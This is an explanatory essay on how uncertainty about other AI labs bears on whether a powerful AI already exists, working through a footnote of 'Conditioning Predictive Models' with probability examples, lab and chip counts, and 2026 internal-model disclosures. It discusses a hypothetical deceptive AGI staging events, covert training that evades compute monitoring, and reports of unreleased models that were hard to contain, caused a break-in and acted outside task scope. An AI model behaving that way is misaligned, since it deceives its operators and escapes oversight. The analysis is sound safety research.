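# How uncertainty about other AI labs affects the probability that a powerful AI already exists

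## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Nobody outside an AI lab knows exactly what it has built, and this uncertainty alone can make it fairly likely that some lab already has a more powerful AI system than any the public has seen. A lab here means any company or state project that can train AI systems at or near the most capable level. Labs use some models internally before releasing them and never release others, so outsiders can only estimate what these internal models can do.

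*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper about getting safe work out of language models, makes the claim in a one-sentence footnote (number 24). It states that uncertainty about events at other labs could by itself drive the probability that other powerful AIs exist "quite high". The paper gives no number or derivation for this. The footnote supports a larger argument in the main text that imagining a future in which AI progress stops cannot push the probability of a powerful AI below the probability that one exists today (the floor).

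In the main text, Hubinger and colleagues, writing in January 2023, describe some later date at which somebody has already built a very strong model. Anyone reasoning at that date knows that such systems are possible and that at least one lab has built one, which makes it much easier to believe that another lab has too. The footnote is therefore not a guess about what labs were hiding in January 2023.

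### What the paper was for

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use very capable language models without having to trust them, and without a way to read off what they know. They proposed treating a language model as a predictive model, meaning an AI system that only estimates what text or data an observer would see, given the text or data it has received so far. They compare the training data to camera footage. The "camera" is the whole process of collecting and filtering text from the internet, and the model predicts what that camera would show next. An operator steers the model by supplying the beginning of a document for it to continue.

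They had in mind using the model for research, particularly on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A good enough predictive model could show what human researchers would write after years of further work, and its operators could read the answer. Hubinger and colleagues tried a miniature version on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When they gave it only a title promising a full solution to the alignment problem, it wrote that no single solution exists. Adding the words "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group) changed what sort of document the model was predicting, and it produced one that claimed to contain a solution. They concede that this shows only that they had elicited an article claiming to solve alignment.

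An earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), sketched a much more elaborate prompt. It describes a world that bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, spends 2% of GDP on alignment, and keeps both up for two thousand years, after which researchers publish a textbook. The model's task is to write the textbook. A reader commented that the most likely history behind such a strange world might be that a deceptive AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a person) had taken over a couple of years ago and was staging odd events so that somebody would simulate it. Someone replied by asking why that should be more likely than people having done the odd thing themselves. The answer depends heavily on how probable the hidden AI was to begin with.

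Other AIs endanger the plan because it works only while the model is predicting people. If the most likely author of the requested text is an AI, the model will predict what that AI would write. If that AI is malign, meaning that it would try to deceive or harm the people who read its output, the operators will receive the model's best prediction of that deceptive or harmful text. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading such an output is always fatal.

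Asking a model for better work makes the problem worse, because a powerful AI becomes a more likely author. They give the example of chess, where an exceptionally strong game almost certainly meant two exceptional human players in 1990 and a machine in 2022. They also report a small sign of the effect in practice, in which an OpenAI model, asked to continue an essay on the future of AI, ended by attributing the essay to "an AI writer". This evidence is thin, and it supports the point less well than the chess example. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model in ways that may have inclined it to describe itself as an AI, and the model gave a human-sounding name when the question of authorship came at the top of the essay.

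So they looked for hypothetical scenarios in which other AIs would be rare, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories or a long slump in AI research. The footnote appears where they explain why that search is limited.

### Prior, posterior and conditioning

The argument uses two ideas from probability, the prior and the posterior. Suppose a bus is due at eight. Out of 100 mornings, the company cancels it on 10. It arrives later than ten past on 30, and by ten past on the other 60. Before leaving the house, a commuter should give cancellation a probability of 10%. This is the prior, the probability before taking an observation into account. If the bus has not come by ten past eight, the morning must be one of the 10 cancellations or the 30 late arrivals. The probability of cancellation is now 10 in 40, or 25%. This is the posterior, the probability after taking the observation into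 account.

We get from one figure to the other by conditioning, which means working out a probability on the supposition that somebody has made some observation. The observation can be hypothetical. The commuter could do the same calculation the night before, about a wait that may never happen, and the paper's operators do this when they give a model news from an imaginary future.

Now suppose the commuter waits until half past eight, and the bus comes later than that on only 5 of the 90 mornings when it runs. Cancellation then accounts for 10 of the 15 mornings when no bus would have come by then, or two thirds. Cancellations are no more common than before, but the longer wait has ruled out many of the mornings when the bus is just late, and it can't rule out any when the bus is cancelled.

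Bayes' rule puts this in a form that is quicker to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation if it is false)

For the bus at half past eight, the prior odds on cancellation are 10 to 90. The observation is certain if the company cancelled and has a probability of 5 in 90 otherwise, so the odds become 2 to 1, which matches the probability of two thirds. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, applies the same calculation to a hidden, manipulative AGI. It assumes that such an AGI could and would arrange the world to fit whatever the operators ask to see. Asking for something that would happen naturally with probability *x* then multiplies the odds on the AGI by 1/*x*. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and the operators ask for a one-in-a-thousand event, they end at 1 to 10. The multiplication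 is correct, but the assumption that a hidden AGI would arrange whatever the operators ask to see is much stronger than any assumption in the bus example.

Two further features of conditioning matter for the claim about labs. First, later observations can change the probability of earlier facts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. Similarly, a report from 2030 can be evidence about what a lab had in 2026. Second, the operators can condition only on observations. They can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a screen in front of the camera could produce the same picture. Likewise, they can give a model a newspaper article reporting that no lab has a powerful AI, but the same article could appear even if a lab had one.

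### Existence, public knowledge and future construction

People arguing about hidden AI tend to mix up three questions: whether a powerful AI exists, whether the public knows of one, and whether somebody will build one later. Someone with a single set of beliefs would answer each question differently.

As an illustration, suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the world might be. In 10 of them, a lab secretly has a powerful AI today. In 60, nobody has one yet, but somebody will by the end of 2030. In the remaining 30, it comes later or never. Someone with these beliefs should put the probability that a powerful AI exists today at 10%. The probability that the public knows of one is zero, because no lab has announced one in any of the 100 cases. The probability that one exists by the end of 2030 is 70%, but the probability that the first is still to come and arrives by then is 60%. Someone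 who assumes that none exists today would leave out the 10 secret cases and get 60 in 90, or about 67%.

These figures are so close that people rarely notice which one they have quoted, but they can change differently when news arrives. A collapse in chip supply, for example, would affect the 60 worlds where somebody still has to build the system, but not the 10 where a lab already has, so those 10 set the floor.

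The lack of an announcement shows only that the public doesn't know of a powerful AI. One could still exist because there is a disclosure lag, the time between a capability first existing inside a lab and the public learning of it. Equally, believing that powerful AI will arrive soon isn't enough to conclude that it is already here. The two beliefs are somewhat related, though, since anyone who thinks the technology is very close should allow that a lab may have built it last month.

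### Which threshold

These probabilities are meaningless until someone defines "powerful". If the threshold is low enough, the probability is one, because systems that meet it are already public. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. They also helped solve a series of conjectures in combinatorics, some of them for a 16-year-old school student running her own AI pipeline on a laptop. In 2023, a person might have worried that some lab secretly owned a system able to beat experts in many fields, but such systems are now on sale.

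The label "AGI" doesn't help much in defining the next threshold up. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has slipped since only technical papers used it. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Astra meets that definition, its release publicly settled the question of whether a powerful AI already exists. But ARC Prize, which runs one of the main tests of how well models handle unfamiliar problems, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

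Astra's scores at release show how both sides could look at the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office processes. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. Whether that counts as AGI depends on how the term is defined, so full access to every lab's servers would not resolve the disagreement.

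From here on, "powerful AI" means an AI system that outperforms people in virtually every field, unless another threshold is named. At this threshold, whether such a system already exists is still an open factual question in late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the two companies' internal models are far stronger than their public ones but do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Far surpassing people is a slightly higher bar than outperforming them, and Mills covers only two labs, so this evidence narrows the question but does not settle it.

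The 2023 paper is loose about which AIs it means. Within three sentences, the main text refers to a "superintelligent" AI, a footnote to "powerful" AIs, and the main text again to a "malign" superintelligent one. Hubinger and colleagues may well have meant roughly the same systems throughout. Read literally, though, superintelligent AIs can be a much smaller group than powerful ones, and malign superintelligent AIs a much smaller group still. Suppose that out of 100 worlds, 20 have a powerful AI, 8 have a superintelligent one, and only 2 have one that is also malign. The footnote's "quite high" probability applies to all 20 worlds with a powerful AI, but the threat to the paper's research plan arises in only 2 of them. Ignorance about other labs could therefore be ample reason to believe that a strong hidden model exists and still give little reason to believe that a hostile one does.

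### The forecaster and the predictive model

Both a human forecaster and a predictive model can estimate the probability that a powerful AI already exists. The forecaster reads the news, perhaps knows people at the labs, and wants a probability in order to decide something. The model's estimate never appears as a number, but it shapes the text the model produces, because the model has to settle on a likely author.

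The model and its operators may assign different probabilities. In another footnote, Hubinger and colleagues warn that the floor depends on the model's beliefs, not the operators'. The operators might think a nuclear war fairly likely and choose it as a safe way of imagining a world without new AI. If the model predicts international politics better and gives such a war a very low probability, it may rate a hidden AI faking the evidence as more likely. The difference can also be deliberate. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* has its planners assume that their own world contains no manipulative AGI, because if it does they have lost anyway. That may be sensible for planning, but the model has no reason to make the same assumption.

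The predictive model is also somewhat idealised. In late 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that, as the 2023 paper had argued, training on prediction alone had kept producing predictors rather than agents with aims of their own, even at much larger scale. He lowered his estimate of the chance that such training leads to catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%. He was more worried about developers then adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and applying it to long real-world tasks. It is uncertain how far a model still behaves as a predictor after reinforcement learning, and the 2023 paper also left that question open.

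## How doubts about several labs combine into one probability

A person can consistently think it unlikely that any particular lab has a powerful AI but fairly likely that at least one does. The footnote by Hubinger and colleagues seems to rely on this.

Suppose there are five labs, and an outsider gives each a 5% chance of having a powerful AI. (The 5% is made up for illustration.) Adding the five chances gives 25%, which is slightly too high, because a case in which two labs both have one enters the sum twice. It is easier to start with the chance that no lab has one. Each lab lacks a powerful AI with probability 95%. If the labs are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the outsider's estimate for the others, the chance that all five lack one is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77.4%. In the other 22.6% of cases, at least one lab has a powerful AI. For *n*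 independent labs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the formula is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten labs each have an independent 5% chance of having a powerful AI, the chance that at least one has it is 40.1%. With five such labs, it is 22.6%. Five labs with unequal chances of 10%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% give nearly the same result, 22.9%, because their chances also add up to 25%. When the individual chances are small, the total depends mainly on their sum.

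### When labs succeed or fail together

The formula is correct only if the labs are independent, but real labs read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people and buy the same chips. In the extreme case, all five need the same discovery, which has a 5% chance of having happened, and every lab would use it at once. The chance that at least one lab has a powerful AI is then 5%, the same as for one lab alone.

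At the opposite extreme, the world might have only enough chips for one lab to build a powerful AI. No two labs could then both have one, so the probability that at least one does would be the sum of the five estimates, 25%. Five estimates of 5% therefore only narrow that probability to between 5% and 25%. Assuming independence for lack of better information gives a figure near the top of that range.

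A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that a powerful AI needs some new training technique, that the technique is ready with probability 1/4, and that once it is ready, each of the five labs independently has a 20% chance of having used it successfully. Each lab's overall chance is still 5%, a quarter of 20%. If the technique is ready, the chance that at least one lab has succeeded is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67.2%. Labs can succeed only if it is ready, so the overall chance that at least one has is a quarter of that, about 16.8%.

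The technique is a common cause, a shared factor that makes labs succeed or fail together, and it matters more as the number of labs grows. If fifty labs each had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 92.3%. That probability falls to just under 25% if all fifty need the technique, and adding more labs cannot raise it above 25%, because there is only a 25% chance that the technique is ready.

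When labs' chances of success depend on a common cause, a lab's own result is also evidence about its rivals. In 100 cases that match the example, the technique is missing in 75 and ready in 25, and one particular lab succeeds in 5 of those 25. If the people at that lab know that they tried and failed, 95 cases remain, and the technique is ready in 20 of them, or 21.1%. They should lower their estimate for each other lab from 5% to 4.2%, and their estimate that at least one of the other four has succeeded from 14.8% to 12.4%. The change is small because a lab usually fails even with the technique. If all five labs were certain to succeed or fail together, one lab's failure would mean that the other four had failed too.

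Success is much stronger evidence. If the first lab has built a powerful AI, the technique must be ready, so each rival now has a 20% chance of having succeeded. The chance that at least one of the four rivals has succeeded rises to 59.0%. If the labs were independent, that chance would be 18.5% whatever happened at the first lab.

The footnote concerns a date at which somebody has already built a very strong model. For the builder, shared techniques are a reason to think that rivals have one too, and "quite high" is a fair description of 59%. For a member of the public who knows of no success anywhere, shared techniques lower the combined probability from 22.6% to 16.8%. An outsider who applies the footnote's conclusion without knowing that anyone has succeeded would therefore wrongly think that shared techniques raise this probability.

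It is hard to say how strongly real labs depend on common causes. Some of their techniques are clearly secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its rivals lack something useful. While that information stays secret, success at Anthropic is weaker evidence about the other labs than it would be if they all used the same methods. A leak or a publication would then improve every lab's chances together.

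Chip supply can make the labs' chances of having a powerful AI rise and fall together, or move in opposite directions. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips that year. A production failure would hold every lab back. But when the stock of chips is fixed, any chips one lab gains are unavailable to the others. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. A transfer like this raises one lab's chance and lowers another's, which pushes the probability that at least one lab has a powerful AI towards the sum of their separate probabilities. It is unclear which of the two effects is larger.

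Hubinger and colleagues distinguish independent risks from shared ones in a different part of their paper. They consider replacing one long imagined research project with many short ones run side by side. If each run has an independent probability *p* of producing a deceptive AI's work, the operators can make only about 1/*p* runs before they should expect to meet one. At 5% that is 20 runs, which carry a 64.2% chance of at least one bad result. But if the predictive model already contains the information about whether deceptive AIs are common, and only the operators are unsure, then either every run is bad or none is, and extra runs add no risk. In their footnote about other labs, they don't discuss which of these cases the labs resemble.

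### Whether uncertainty itself raises the probability

The examples above don't test whether uncertainty alone can raise the probability, because they start from a fixed 5%. A test must vary the outsider's uncertainty while keeping their best guess the same.

A lab's capability can be treated as a number. This is a simplification, but a workable one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically combines many tests to put AI models on a single scale, even models that had no tests in common. An outsider has to guess where an internal model with no published scores falls on such a scale. Suppose the guess is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred at 0, and an AI counts as powerful above 2. The standard deviation measures how wide the curve is, and about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre.

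With a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is two standard deviations above the best guess, and the chance that a lab has passed it is 2.3%. If the outsider is less sure, with a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is only one standard deviation away, and the chance is 15.9%. For five independent labs, the chance that at least one has passed the threshold rises from 10.9% to 57.8%, even though the best guess for each lab is unchanged. The larger standard deviation makes both very weak and very strong models more likely, but only the strong ones count towards this chance.

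If the threshold is −1 instead, the outsider thinks each lab has probably passed it already. The same widening of the curve then has the opposite effect, because it mostly adds cases in which the lab is worse than it seems.

| Threshold | Standard deviation | One lab | Five independent labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 57.8% |
| −1 | 1 | 84.1% | 99.99% |
| −1 | 2 | 69.1% | 99.7% |

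Greater uncertainty about a lab's capability raises the probability that it has reached the threshold if the threshold is above the best guess, and lowers that probability if the threshold is below. If the threshold equals the best guess, each lab has a 50% chance of having reached it, however wide the curve is.

The footnote's claim holds for some definitions of "powerful" and fails for others. If "powerful" means outperforming people in virtually every field, the threshold probably lies above the best guess for late 2026, since Mills's report says the internal models of OpenAI and Anthropic don't far surpass people across the board. "Stronger than any public model" is a much lower threshold. Based on the same report, the best guess is that both companies have passed it, and doubt about the report makes a hidden lead less likely because the report is the reason to believe in one.

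The 57.8% also assumes that the outsider's errors about the five labs are unrelated. Under that assumption, someone who knew nothing about the labs, and so had an extremely wide curve, would give each one almost a 50% chance of having a powerful AI and would be about 97% sure that at least one did, which is absurd. In practice, an outsider who underestimates what unpublished techniques can do will underestimate every lab that has them. If half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from an error that applies equally to all five labs, the combined probability falls to about 41%. If all of it does, the combined probability is 15.9%, the same as for one lab.

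A similar problem arises in explaining why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a toy example in which the chance of a civilisation arising at any star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

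Here, admitting uncertainty lowered the estimated probability that anyone else exists. The nine factors are the same for every star, so if their product is tiny, even 100 billion stars may not be enough. The same thing happens with labs. Suppose an outsider thinks that ten labs either all have no chance of having built a powerful AI or all have a 10% chance, and finds the two equally likely. Each lab's average chance is 5%, but the probability that at least one has built a powerful AI is 32.6%. Putting 5% into the formula for every lab would give 40.1%.

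In the bell-curve example, greater uncertainty raised each lab's own chance. Here each lab's average chance stays at 5%, and the uncertainty is about a condition that all the labs share, so the two results don't contradict each other. Someone who is uncertain in both ways has to work out the combined effect before claiming that ignorance makes a powerful AI more likely.

### Counting the labs

An outsider with a sensible estimate for each lab must still decide how many labs to include, and counts based on public information tend to miss some. In 2017, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation, found 45 projects aiming at AGI. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* used better methods and found 72. It also concluded that there had been 70 in 2017, so the first count had missed more than a third of them. GCRI treats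 72 as a lower bound because the survey relied entirely on openly published information. The survey found no large government projects, including military ones, but a search of public information is poorly suited to finding secret projects.

Correcting for this by adding unknown projects to the formula can change the total a lot or very little, depending on the probability given to each. Adding twenty unknown projects at 5% each to the original five labs raises the total from 22.6% to 72.3%, with most of that figure coming from organisations that nobody can name. But projects differ enormously, and the largest in GCRI's survey had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest, so the unknown ones may not all have a 5% chance. If they have a 0.1% chance each, the total rises only to 24.2%.

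Critics can fairly object that all of these totals are invented. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic itself concedes that the world can't see what is happening inside AI labs. Someone asked about a single lab might say 1% or 10% with equal conviction, since both sound like a small chance worth taking seriously. For five independent labs, 1% each gives a total of 4.9%, while 10% each gives 41.0%. For ten labs, the totals are 9.6% and 65.1%. The formula turns a more or less made-up number into a precise-looking answer, and repeating the guess for more labs doesn't make it better informed. The search for alien life has had the same problem. Sandberg and colleagues found that published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million.

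The number of labs, at least, need not be a guess, because training the most capable models takes a great deal of computing power and scarce staff, and outsiders can estimate who has them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 chip equivalents, of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The plausible ranges are wide, at about 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, but all of these companies have far more computing power than a typical start-up.

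Skilled people are also scarce. Epoch AI reports that when Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire. Meta also offered them enormous pay packages. A firm with plenty of chips but no such people belongs much lower on the list.

There are other labs to consider besides those five, which probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The owners of much of the rest are known, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total. But Epoch doesn't know how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to building their own advanced models, and says it could be a lot. Having the most chips also doesn't guarantee having the best model. The Chinese company DeepSeek is not one of those five labs, and its models are not far behind in quality.

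A separate forecast points to a similar number of serious candidates. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 14 to 16 models a year to use at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest training run to date. One lab can train several such models in a year, so the number of labs should be smaller. Seventy serious candidates seems too many, and a reasonable estimate seems to be between five and twelve.

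A secret project would need chips too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce agreements on AI, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This puts a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents is nearly as much as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. To reach it, however, one owner would need to have gathered almost all of the missing chips, and even a facility a tenth of that size would be difficult to hide, though not impossible, according to the study.

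This limit is useful only if powerful models need a lot of chips, and a recent disclosure has weakened that assumption. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so about 29,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The missing million chips could supply more than thirty clusters of that size.

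In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter concluded that covert projects must be easier than people had assumed. A third, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the disclosure covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov added that the consequences depend on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities require.

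Nesov's caution seems right, and there are two further reasons not to assume that 29,000 chips would be enough for a secret lab. First, a lab needs computing for more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development computing for research and experiments rather than final training runs. Second, a covert project would have to know the methods that make training possible with so few chips, and labs guard those closely. Even so, hidden projects are less constrained than they looked a year ago, and the constraint will weaken further if training keeps requiring less computing. Unknown projects should therefore get a small but growing share of the total probability.

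Limiting the number of labs answers only half of the objection, because the chance for each lab is still a guess. But the formula can show what someone must believe to reach a given total. For an even chance that at least one lab has a powerful AI, five independent labs would need a 12.9% chance each, and ten would need 6.7% each. If they all depend on a technique that is only 25% likely to be ready, the total cannot exceed 25%, however many labs there are. Anyone who finds an even chance plausible can therefore check, lab by lab, whether the evidence supports a figure that high.

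## What is known about the models labs have not released

Outsiders have some evidence about the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November and December 2026, both companies published measurements of models they had not released. Over the same period, a reporter described what their employees were saying in private, and METR published what it could from its eleven weeks of work at Anthropic.

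This evidence can test an older estimate of the disclosure lag. In AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group, guessed that the public typically learned of a new capability about three to nine months after a lab first had it. He gave no data for this guess. He expected the lag to grow because the leaders of a project that had built AGI would fear a public backlash, faster work by competitors and a government shutdown, and so would tell very few people. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He allowed that secrecy might be impossible if the training were hard to conceal, for example because the system had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

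The length of a lag depends heavily on which events it is measured between. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a publication date of December 20, 2024 and a release date of April 16, 2025, so the public knew about o3 for almost four months before most people could use it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 the company saw the first results that made it confident in reasoning models. It released its first, o1-preview, about fourteen months later, in September 2024. That lag is well outside Kokotajlo's range, but it is measured from the first evidence that the method would work, when no model yet had o1-preview's abilities.

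### What employees have said and what the models have done

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported on the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people in and around the labs wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones.

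The best public evidence against a hidden powerful AI at these two labs is the same article's statement that internal models have yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Mills does not attribute this statement to a particular source or mention a test behind it. Still, people who fear a technology have more reason to overstate its abilities than to understate them, and at least one of the two dozen sources would probably have mentioned it if a company had built such a model. The number of sources adds less evidence than it seems to, because colleagues see the same demonstrations and hear the same rumours.

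People inside a lab may also be unsure how capable its models are. Pachocki wrote in September that as AI surpasses people in more and more respects, it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable it is. A lab could have a model that meets some definition of powerful AI without having confirmed that it does.

Outsiders can check some of what unreleased models have done. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Unreleased models also caused security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that the OpenAI agents involved (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside the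 scope of their task.

A correct proof is better evidence of a model's ability than an anonymous quotation, but only of its ability in mathematics. At release, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on research mathematics and below half on office processes, which shows that a model's results in one field can reveal little about its ability in another.

The disclosure lag is hard to estimate in all of these cases. The public learned of the Riemann proof in November 2026, but the date Claude first found the argument doesn't appear to be public, nor do the dates OpenAI first obtained its results. The research version of Claude was still unreleased on November 24, so the time from disclosure to release is also unknown. Security incidents might give better dates in future, because a break-in leaves traces on other people's computers and the lab can't fully control when it comes to light.

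### How pretraining loss works

The companies' own figures are more precise, but they need some explanation. Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better.

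Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

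A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 25% the loss would be 1.39, and at 100% it would be zero.

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI tested them all on the same text, which it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of their training.

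GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary. The most recent figures are in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. It gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an internal model from November. These losses mean that the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) each model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the internal model.

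How much one percentage point matters depends on how quickly losses normally fall. Cotra and colleagues find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The internal model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is a little over two months of progress at the recent pace and about sixteen months at the old one.

The recent pace is the better guide if the acceleration is real. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that.

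### How far ahead the internal models are

On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which includes three internal models. He also gave their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Unlike loss, AECI covers the finished model after reinforcement learning. The losses and scores below are those that 机器之心 lists for Anthropic's recent models. Its article puts the launch of Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic announced that model on November 9, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the table gives November:

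| Model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (released) | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (released) | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 (released) | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

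Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest that Anthropic currently uses internally. This leaves open whether the company has a better one that it is still training or has trained but not put to use.

The November internal model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best public score rose by 9.5 points from June to November, so at that pace the internal model is three to four months ahead. The same calculation with loss gives four to five months. These rough estimates suggest that "far more powerful" means something like four months of recent progress, at least for Anthropic.

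In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Lifland (2026) observes that the internal model's lead over Fable 5.2 is about the same as the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A commenter replied that this was on trend, because another Opus model improving at the same pace would have scored about 185 in mid-November. An outsider who extended the trend in Anthropic's public models would therefore have come close to the internal model's score. This is a reason to use a fairly narrow bell curve for the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

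If the months in the table are when each internal model first worked, the figures also show some disclosure lags. Opus 5.5 publicly overtook the August model's AECI score a month later. No model that Anthropic had released by December 4 matched the September model, so the public learned of that level of capability only when Kaplan published the score, two to three months later. The lag for the November model was about a month at most. All three lags are at or below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

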